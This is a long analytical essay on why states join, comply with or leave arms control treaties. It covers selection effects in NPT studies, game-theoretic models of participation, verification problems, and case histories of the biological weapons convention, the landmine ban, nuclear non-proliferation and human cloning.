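Suppose that ten states could build a weapon. Seven join a treaty against it, and none of them builds. The other three stay outside, and all of them build. A researcher who compares the two groups might conclude that the treaty is extremely effective, but the same observations could come from either of these situations:

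| | The treaty changes nothing | The treaty restrains three states |
|---|---|---|
| Members that never wanted the weapon | 7 | 4 |
| Members that would have built it without the treaty | 0 | 3 |
| States outside the treaty, all of which build | 3 | 3 |
| Total that would build without the treaty | 3 | 6 |
| Total that build with the treaty | 3 | 3 |

This is the selection effect: a treaty can seem to restrain its members when they would have held back anyway.

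Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful. For example, a powerful ally might press the five states most eager to build a dangerous technology to join, while five uninterested states stay out. If the treaty stops three of the eager states, two of the five members still build the technology and none of the outsiders does. The treaty then seems to encourage building, even though all five members would have built the technology without it.

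*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes another possibility, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could restrain a state that was sincere when it joined. One government may join willingly, and a later one may want the bomb but fear that expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. Researchers cannot easily tell such states from those that never changed their minds, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

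*Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, by Fuhrmann and Li, provides direct evidence that willingness affects who joins treaties. It covers all 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. States involved in military conflicts, or with resources useful for a nuclear programme, were less likely to ratify. States that expected future conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, perhaps because nuclear powers are asked to promise not to attack members with nuclear weapons.

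Because researchers can't assign states to treaties at random, they usually rely on one of two methods to compare members with non-members. Matching pairs each member with a non-member that looks similar in ways that might affect willingness, such as its wealth, its rivals and its recent conflicts, but it fails if important differences remain hidden. A selection model estimates the decision to join together with later behaviour and allows unmeasured factors to influence both, but it depends on assumptions about those factors that researchers may be unable to check.

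### What the estimates show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu applied matching to the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Each observation was one country in one year. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then compared observations of members and non-members that were similar in this likelihood and in other respects. In the matched sample, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Members were also less likely to acquire the weapons.

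Earlier findings were less consistent. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments keep nuclear programmes secret, so researchers disagree about when the programmes began and ended. There are also so few programmes that reclassifying one or two can change a result.

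CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Their method cannot fully capture a government's private wish for nuclear weapons, although their checks suggest that any hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. There are also few non-members that can usefully be compared with members. When Chayes and Chayes wrote, more than 130 states had joined the treaty, and the holdouts they listed were Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. Several of these had nuclear weapons or had worked towards them, so they differed from most members in their willingness to develop them.

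The treaty's record fits either explanation. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea withdrew in the first 50 years, and that no state built nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections. Inspections may have stopped some governments from building weapons, but others may have accepted inspections because they had no weapons program to hide.

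The treaty's effect may also depend on whether a state already has a nuclear programme. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative treats starting a programme, acquiring weapons and giving up a programme as separate steps. It finds that the non-proliferation regime, meaning the treaty and the rules around it, discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that have one less likely to give it up. Selection may explain the second result. If the regime deters half-hearted governments from starting, those that start anyway will tend to be the most determined.

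A similar dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which states undertake not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reanalysed the question with a selection model and concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own, because unmeasured conditions that led states to accept the obligation also made them more likely to comply with it.

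Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that von Stein's model depended on strong statistical assumptions. When they used matching instead, most of the difference between the two groups of states remained. They also argued that a treaty can both attract states inclined to comply and make them comply more. Evidence of selection therefore does not show that a treaty is useless. But the exchange also shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. This problem is probably worse for secret weapons programmes, because governments hide their behaviour as well as their intentions.

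Comparing members with non-members can also miss the reassurance a treaty provides, which is one of its most important effects. A conditional restrainer may hold back because a treaty has reassured it about its neighbours, even if it never joins. The comparison then makes membership look less important than it is, because the treaty also restrains a non-member. Among members, a government that joined only after its neighbours did may look as if it never wanted the weapon, when in fact the treaty made restraint safe.

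### Why states stay outside

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) explains why broad treaties often achieve little. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that when many countries could join, such agreements tend to have few members if cooperation would bring large benefits, and tend to have many only if it would add little.

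A simplified example gives the same result. Suppose each of ten identical states loses 2.5 if it forgoes a technology, but by doing so reduces the danger to all ten, itself included, by an amount worth 1 to each. No state would forgo the technology alone, but three that agree to do so together each have a net gain of 0.5. If one left the agreement, the other two would no longer gain from restraint, so everyone would get nothing. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying outside and only 1.5 by joining. If each state instead loses 8.5 by forgoing the technology, members gain only when at least nine take part, and nine join.

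| Cost of forgoing the technology | Members | Total gain if all ten forgo it | Total gain under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

Nearly every state joins the second treaty, but it achieves less than the first.

A minimum-participation clause can bring in more members by delaying a treaty until enough states have ratified it. If the first treaty takes effect only when all ten states have joined, each gets 7.5 by joining and nothing by refusing. But the others may not stick to the clause. If one state refuses, the remaining nine can still get 6.5 each by going ahead without it. The state that refused then gets 9, so a state does better by refusing if it expects the others to go ahead.

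A clause requiring all ten states to join before a treaty takes effect is more believable when a single developer endangers everyone, because nine states would then gain nothing by going ahead without the tenth. Ten states that would each forgo the technology if the others did could therefore make a stable agreement with such a clause. However, one state determined to develop the technology regardless would prevent the treaty from taking effect. A similar clause, requiring ratification by 44 named states, has kept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 from coming into force.

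In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett found that side payments can increase participation when countries differ greatly, but that among identical countries they do so only if the countries can commit themselves. In the ten-state example, each of the three members could pay a fourth state 0.5 to join and be left with 1. But any of the three could then get 3 by leaving while the other three carried on, so the arrangement is unstable.

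Suppose instead that four of the ten states are very worried and gain 3 each time any state forgoes the technology, while the other six gain only 0.5. The worried states forgo it without a treaty, since 3 is more than the cost of 2.5. Each of the others needs a payment of at least 2. The worried states can pay all six for a total of 12, or 3 per worried state, and each worried state gains 18 from the six states' restraint. They may still argue over who pays, and if preferences were hidden, some worried states might pose as reluctant ones to get paid.

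Negotiators may also have to choose between a demanding treaty and one with many members. Five states that each give up half of a dangerous activity remove more of it than ten states that each give up 20%. Downs and colleagues suggest that many of the most demanding agreements have few members partly because including states that would often break the rules would force the others to accept weaker rules. But a small group of cautious states offers little protection if one outsider can cause a disaster.

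### When unequal interest helps

Differences between actors can also help a group obtain a shared benefit. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group may obtain such a benefit if one member values it enough to pay for it alone. Suppose the benefit costs $10 and each of ten members values it at $2. It is worth $20 to the group, but no member will pay for it alone. If one member instead values it at $11 and the other nine at $1 each, the total is still $20, but the first member will pay. The others contribute nothing, which Olson described as the exploitation of the great by the small.

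The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver developed this idea in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). They considered projects in which early contributions achieve little and later ones achieve much more. A few people with unusually strong interest or large resources can make the early contributions, after which others find it worthwhile to join. Unequal groups are more likely to contain such people than equal groups with the same average interest.

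The argument applies well to the parts of an agreement that one state can provide for all. A very worried government could pay for satellites and inspectors, develop a safer substitute, or compensate reluctant states. It could also help states that want to comply but can't. Chayes and Chayes note that when the Soviet Union broke up, many of its successor states may have lacked the money or expertise to destroy the weapons START required them to.

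Olson's logic does not apply to restraint itself. A worried state can forgo a technology only on its own behalf, and if one developer is enough for a catastrophe, the worried state's extra caution does not make up for another state's eagerness. The logic does apply if the worried state can pay the eager one to stop. Payment may even work better with one very worried state than with several moderately worried ones, each hoping that the others will pay.

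States also differ in their ability to develop a technology, which can make agreement harder. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that usually only a few states can exploit a new technology at first. They tend to focus on its benefits, while states that expect mainly risks want limits, so early agreements tend to be weak. As the technology spreads, states' interests converge, but by then industries and institutions have formed around it and are hard to change. Rabitz illustrates the theory with nuclear power and synthetic biology but does not test it statistically. If the theory is right, the gradual approach that worked for the ozone layer may fail for many technologies, because weak early rules can influence all later ones. However, an early agreement needs the consent of fewer states capable of exploiting the technology.

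### What inspectors can see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that two states may both prefer an agreement and still fail to make one, because neither can safely prove that it is complying. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but the same access may show a rival where a state is weak or where to attack it. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side reveals too much for the other to accept.

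Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Their explanation doesn't require either side to be especially keen on weapons, so a failed negotiation is poor evidence that one of them was an unconditional developer.

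Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make the problem worst. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and split some into periods as the technology changed, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case on how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, considering its appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. They also rated how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. The more widely a technology is used, the more an inspector may learn about matters outside the agreement. They then examined the obstacles negotiators had faced.

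| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | States agreed limits with few problems of this kind |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones |
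| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

Long-range rockets show how a change in technology can make agreement easier. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it and the Soviet Union each used similar rockets and launch sites for weapons and space exploration. The United States wanted to inspect all of them, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still took off from large open sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the difference between the rockets also mattered.

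Technology in space changed in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In June 1979 the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles while making little progress on satellites. Their general hostility cannot easily explain this difference, but they may have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than additional missiles.

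The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. During the 1967 NPT talks, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They did not mention a wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in showing the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

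The study covers every technology that met its definition, so it is not limited to convenient cases. However, it relies on judgements about each technology's features and what obstructed each negotiation, and its most favourable group contains only two cases. It also sets aside differences in power, politics and willingness in order to isolate the effect of the technology. Its results show which agreements are harder to verify, but they do not measure how much that matters compared with a state's determination to build.

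Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the most difficult group, because its military and civilian uses will be hard to tell apart and it will spread throughout armies and economies. They suggest that states might do better to restrict harmful behaviour than possession, though states could then respond only after the damage was done. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids the problem by limiting all large training runs, whether military or civilian. This makes a ban easier to check, because inspectors would not have to tell the two apart, but it also means losing civilian benefits.

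## Case histories of states

The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the hardest agreements to verify and the best-documented case of a government joining a ban it intended to break. The states that most wanted landmines openly stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning them. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it. The United Nations negotiated over human cloning for four years without producing a treaty.

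### A secret developer inside a ban

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

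Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had fully tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

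The Soviet leaders gave up very little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It provided for no inspectors, so they could keep every laboratory, and it did not ban research, so work on plague or anthrax was not in itself evidence of a breach. Refusing to sign would have drawn attention to their programme and given other governments a reason to keep theirs. As a member, the Soviet Union could expect its rivals to stay disarmed while it built weapons. The United States had already disarmed without a treaty, but a later president could have reversed that policy alone. The convention made the policy a legal obligation and also bound countries that had made no such promise.

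The Soviet leaders' reasons for wanting biological weapons are less clear. The programme dated from 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy and no other country had such a programme. This suggests that Soviet officials saw a benefit in the weapons themselves and were not only responding to a rival. After 1972, the programme's main supporters were a few senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and the officials who ran military industry. Foreign governments would have had to know what this small group wanted to judge how willing the Soviet Union was to develop such weapons.

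Fear of a secret American programme is another possible motive. After November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to suggest falsely to Soviet intelligence that the United States was still developing biological weapons in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about a choice made in 1971.

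Western governments suspected the Soviet Union long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the possibility of a breach the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Chas (2022) notes that the full extent of the programme emerged only in the 1990s, after defections. The first important defector, the director of a major laboratory, reached Britain in October 1989.

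Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors privately pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. When a Biopreparat official delivered the programme's written denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

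Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to visits. Talks about the visits broke down in 1996, and three military sites were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. Funding worked better than pressure, as the United States and the European Union gained access for Western experts to the plants run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry by paying to convert them to civilian work.

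Neither the United States nor Britain resumed its own programme in response. Ignorance explains part of their restraint, but the United States had suspected a breach for a decade and had strong evidence by 1990. A better explanation is that they had little use for the weapons. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were comparatively easy to agree because some powerful states thought these weapons less effective than others they already had. For the same reason, they cared less about monitoring. A nuclear power could threaten to answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and the systems the Soviet Union built to deliver biological weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. For this one weapon, the United States behaved like the unconditional doves in Baliga and Sjöström's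 later model, which don't arm even when certain that a rival has.

Trager thinks the convention has probably made biological weapons much less important in world affairs, even though the Soviet Union breached it. Only one government, Syria's, had recently claimed to possess them, and scientists could not admit to working on them. But public claims don't reliably reveal secret programmes. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, and South Africa, a full member, both worked on biological weapons in the 1980s. Trager acknowledges that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the convention.

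### Open refusal and later exit

By the mid-1990s, talks on landmines within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users would not. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed these talks. In October 1996, at the end of a conference of 50 states, he invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did so in December 1997. Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, and to destroy their stocks within four years.

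The negotiators got a strict treaty banning anti-personnel mines by going ahead without the states that most wanted them. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 countries still outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Everyone knew these governments' positions, so no state joined expecting Russia to disarm too. The treaty still required real sacrifices from some members. By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines.

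Some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty also held back. The United States refused to join because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. But according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Global Rift credits the treaty with making mines shameful even among non-members. The United States may also have had little need for mines in the wars it was fighting.

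Russia's neighbours joined the landmine ban treaty gradually. Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia followed in 2004 and Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) explains that Finland and Poland waited until they were confident their armies had alternatives. Each then destroyed about a million mines.

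Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland became the first states to leave the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, all after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal in March 2025 because military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18 (Babel, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). The five governments gave notice between June and August 2025, and the last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

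All five countries became members while Russia was outside, so Russia's refusal to join cannot by itself explain their exits. They left after Russia's conduct changed. Estonia gave the war against Ukraine as the reason in its formal notice. Finland's president, Stubb, said in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that the country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a non-member and had seen how Russia wages war.

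The war also made mines look more useful. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes the fortified line of more than 800 km that Russia built in southern Ukraine, whose dense minefields did much to blunt Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A study by the Finnish armed forces, reported by The Barents Observer, found that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties, and be simple enough for a conscript army to use.

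None of the five governments wanted mines to counter Russia's mines. A Finnish minefield is meant to delay an invading army and offers no protection from a Russian minefield. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland might therefore have wanted mines back even if Russia had joined the treaty and complied with it. A ban on one weapon can fail because of a threat that the ban does not cover.

The five governments seem to have kept much the same moral objections to mines while the expected benefit of having mines grew. The ministers restated their commitment to protecting civilians. Stubb promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage during peacetime, and the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says that the country will go on supporting mine clearance abroad. A government leaving a humanitarian treaty has good reason to say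 such things whatever it believes. But Finland's decision began with the military study, and the war explains the timing better than a change of conscience in five countries at once.

The treaty's rules on leaving also affected the timing. A member that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. The rule was meant to keep states in the treaty during a war, but it gave members that feared invasion a reason to leave early, since waiting for an invasion would be too late. Ukraine, a member since 2006, was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's difficulty helps explain why the five left when they did.

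Russia's conduct may not have been the only cause. In early March 2025, less than two weeks before the four ministers' statement, President Trump had said that the United States might not defend NATO allies that spent too little on defence. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so the danger from Russia did not lead every neighbour to leave. However, Norway's border with Russia is just under 200 km long, and Finland's is almost seven times as long. Ivanova, writing from Minsk in *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall* (2026), notes that Belarus has stayed as well. As Russia's ally, Belarus has no Russian invasion to fear.

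The other members did little in response. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", which New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. No other member has followed the five so far. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands have joined since the start of 2025, and the treaty had 162 members in November 2026.

The effect on the number of mines could be much larger than the effect on membership. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines (The National, *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria*, 2026), roughly 15 times as many as it destroyed. Finland plans to buy one million for €100 million and to begin production in 2028 (Zaghloul, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, 2026). Together, the mines in these plans would equal more than a quarter of all those that members have destroyed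 under the treaty.

Restraint among non-members has also weakened. In December 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American mine use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes Landmine Monitor's finding that American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, in Iran in March 2026. Ukraine is producing anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed, and dropping them from drones.

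### Near-universal restraint with a few holdouts

The NPT, in force since 1970, openly treats states differently. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

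Most industrial countries could build nuclear weapons, but far fewer have done so than forecasters expected in the 1960s. Of the nine states that have them today, only three acquired them after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, divide ways to prevent their spread into those that limit a state's ability to build them and those that reduce its desire to do so.

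Limiting states' ability to build a dangerous technology mostly delays them. The United States tried secrecy in 1946, but Soviet spies had already obtained much of the information, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most important fact, that a bomb would work. Export controls have lasted longer. Under the NPT, states may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment only where international inspectors can monitor its use. The inspectors are meant to detect any diversion of material to a bomb early enough for other governments to react. Smugglers and less scrupulous suppliers have weakened the controls, and poor countries can now do what only rich ones could in the 1960s.

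Alliances affect a state's willingness to build nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend Japan and the members of NATO, and most of these countries have chosen not to seek nuclear weapons. In the arms race game, such a promise reduces the loss from being the side without the weapon, because an attacker would risk American retaliation. An ally can then forgo the weapon even when it knows that a rival has it. The promise also gives the United States influence over its allies, since an ally that built its own bomb might lose American protection.

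Sanctions penalize countries for building weapons. American agreements to supply civilian nuclear technology end if the partner tests a nuclear weapon or breaks the inspection rules, and the UN Security Council can impose measures ranging from travel bans on individuals to a full embargo. Sanctions presumably work best on countries that trade a lot and have allies they could lose, but these are often not the countries most determined to build weapons.

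Some states gave up programmes or weapons they already had, for very different reasons:

- South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and the fighting on its borders came to an end and the white government prepared to give up power.
- Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders.
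- Libya ended a secret programme in 2004 after years of sanctions and a negotiation with the United States and Britain.
- Iraq lost its programme to UN inspectors after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.
- Syria lost a secretly built reactor to an Israeli air strike in 2007.

Only the first three states made anything like a choice to forgo nuclear weapons. In Iraq and Syria, outsiders removed the means of building a bomb without the government's agreement. The small number of nuclear powers therefore cannot be credited entirely to states keeping their word.

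Russia broke its promise to Ukraine in 2014, when it seized Crimea. This is now a discouraging example for states deciding whether to give up a weapon in return for assurances. But Ukraine's alternatives in 1994 were poor, because Moscow still held the missiles' launch codes and Ukraine badly needed Western help.

The North Korean case tested several of these methods. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which offered it nuclear power stations in return. This reversed the usual selection effect, because an outside power had brought in a state that probably wanted the weapon. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice a day before the three-month waiting period ended.

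In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for a side payment of fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, while construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

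The Security Council imposed sanctions that month and tightened them after later tests, but North Korea kept building nuclear weapons. Inspections had given warning of the program and the 1994 deal had delayed it, but neither could stop a government willing to accept isolation. Nobody was willing to risk a war on the Korean peninsula to stop it by force.

South Korea and Japan had the most to fear from North Korea's nuclear weapons and could have built their own, yet neither has. Most South Koreans in the survey by Sukin and colleagues would have approved of a South Korean bomb, so public reluctance alone does not explain their government's restraint. The two countries' alliances with the United States are the most likely reason, but no controlled comparison exists, and statistical estimates leave the NPT's own contribution uncertain. If the alliances keep both countries from building nuclear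 weapons, doubts about American protection could endanger the NPT more than another North Korean test would.

### Cloning without a treaty

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, which raised the possibility that someone would clone a human being. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a binding ban on reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. No government defended the practice, and a treaty limited to reproductive cloning could probably have won almost universal support.

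The dispute was over research cloning. Scientists would create an embryo by the same first steps as in reproductive cloning, then take stem cells from it to study disease or grow tissue, which would destroy the embryo. The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and many Catholic countries wanted one treaty against both kinds of cloning. Those who believed that an embryo has the moral standing of a person objected that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would require scientists to destroy every cloned embryo. They also argued that once laboratories were producing cloned embryos, no one could reliably stop somebody from implanting one. Britain, Belgium, China, Japan and others thought that research cloning might lead to valuable treatments and wanted each country to decide for itself.

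Neither group would accept the other's text. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, and the Assembly later shortened the delay to one. When the next round also failed, Italy proposed a non-binding declaration. The Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", and governments disagreed about whether these words covered cloning for research. Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning.

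Willingness also changed during the talks. Spain had sponsored the broad ban with the United States, but it voted against the declaration in 2005, a year after its voters replaced a conservative government with a socialist one.

Unlike in the other cases, the states most opposed to the technology did the most to prevent a binding agreement. They could have had a treaty against reproductive cloning, which everyone condemned, but they preferred no treaty to one that seemed to approve of research cloning. Their choice was understandable if they thought research cloning a grave wrong and hoped to win the argument later. It also meant that the world lost a legal barrier to reproductive cloning because states disagreed about research cloning.

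That loss has mattered little so far. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol prohibits it in the states that have ratified it. A company linked to a religious sect announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 but never provided evidence, and nobody has demonstrated one since. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg attributes the restrictions' success simply to very low demand. Cloning animals also fails often and can produce serious defects, which would deter most doctors and parents even where human cloning was legal. Research cloning continued in countries that allowed it, though scientists later found ways to make similar cells without embryos.

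### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Main source of the difference | Did others know? | What happened to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Expected military benefit | They suspected by 1980 and had strong evidence by 1990 | One major member cheated, and its main rivals still held back |
| Landmines | Military benefit, which grew with fear of Russia | Yes | Large states stayed out, five members left, and 162 remain |
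| Nuclear weapons | Fear of rivals, and the wish for power and status | Mostly, though several programmes began in secret | Four armed states are outside, and nearly all others hold back |
| Human cloning | Moral views about embryos | Yes | No global treaty, but no confirmed cloned birth |

In every case, unequal willingness limited membership or weakened the terms, but it never led to a general return to the technology. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads from state to state only if most states would lose heavily by going without a weapon that a rival has. Nuclear weapons protected the United States and Britain from that loss when the Soviet Union cheated, and alliances with the United States have protected South Korea and Japan. Countries that went without cloning faced no such loss, because a cloned child in one country would not have threatened its neighbours. The five countries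 that left the landmine treaty also belong to NATO, but they expected to fight the first days of a war on their own territory, whatever their allies did later.

Whether other states knew about a difference in willingness mattered less in these cases than in the models. The Soviet Union's hidden willingness to develop biological weapons badly damaged trust when it was discovered, but the Biological Weapons Convention survived. Russia's open refusal to ban landmines did no visible harm for 15 years or more, then contributed to withdrawals from the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine. One clear advantage of openness was that states joining the treaty could plan for Russian mines from the beginning.

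Scharre (2018) instead argues that bans last because states fear that their enemies will retaliate in kind, and that treaties mainly provide a clear line. Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, while Japan used it against China, which had none. This fear explains restraint in using a weapon better than restraint in building one. The United States had no germ weapons to retaliate with after the 1970s, and South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so both relied on a threat other than retaliating in kind themselves.

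Scharre's point about clear lines fits the landmine treaty, whose complete ban achieved much more than the earlier rules on how to use mines. In the cloning talks, however, the clearest line, a ban on all cloning, was the one that divided governments most.

### Cases missing from the record

These four cases were chosen because they differ, so they cannot show how often unequal willingness defeats an agreement, and other choices would have made agreements look less likely to succeed. In 1946, for example, American officials proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. The Soviet Union would not accept the strict inspections and penalties in the American plan, and the United States would not give up its bombs without them. They reached no agreement, and an arms race followed. The stakes were higher than in any of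 the four cases, neither side had an ally that could protect it, and the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb.

Historians also find it easier to study weapons that exist than weapons that nobody built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all looked into spreading radioactive dust as a weapon and dropped the idea, even though a proposed treaty against it failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb several hundred thousand times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima, and no government built it. States have begun or seriously considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many similar decisions must be recorded only in closed archives, or not recorded at all because an official rejected the proposal at a single meeting. Restraint is therefore probably more common than the famous cases suggest.

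Much of this restraint is poor evidence about agreements, however, because a state that drops a useless or ruinously expensive weapon gives up nothing it wanted. Sandberg finds that bans tend to succeed when few people want the technology, or when it needs large, costly and visible facilities. The 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon has held, but no one has yet found a reliable way to do it. It is also hard to distinguish a weapon that could not have worked from one that a government gave up out of caution, because abandoned projects rarely get far enough to show whether the weapon would have worked.

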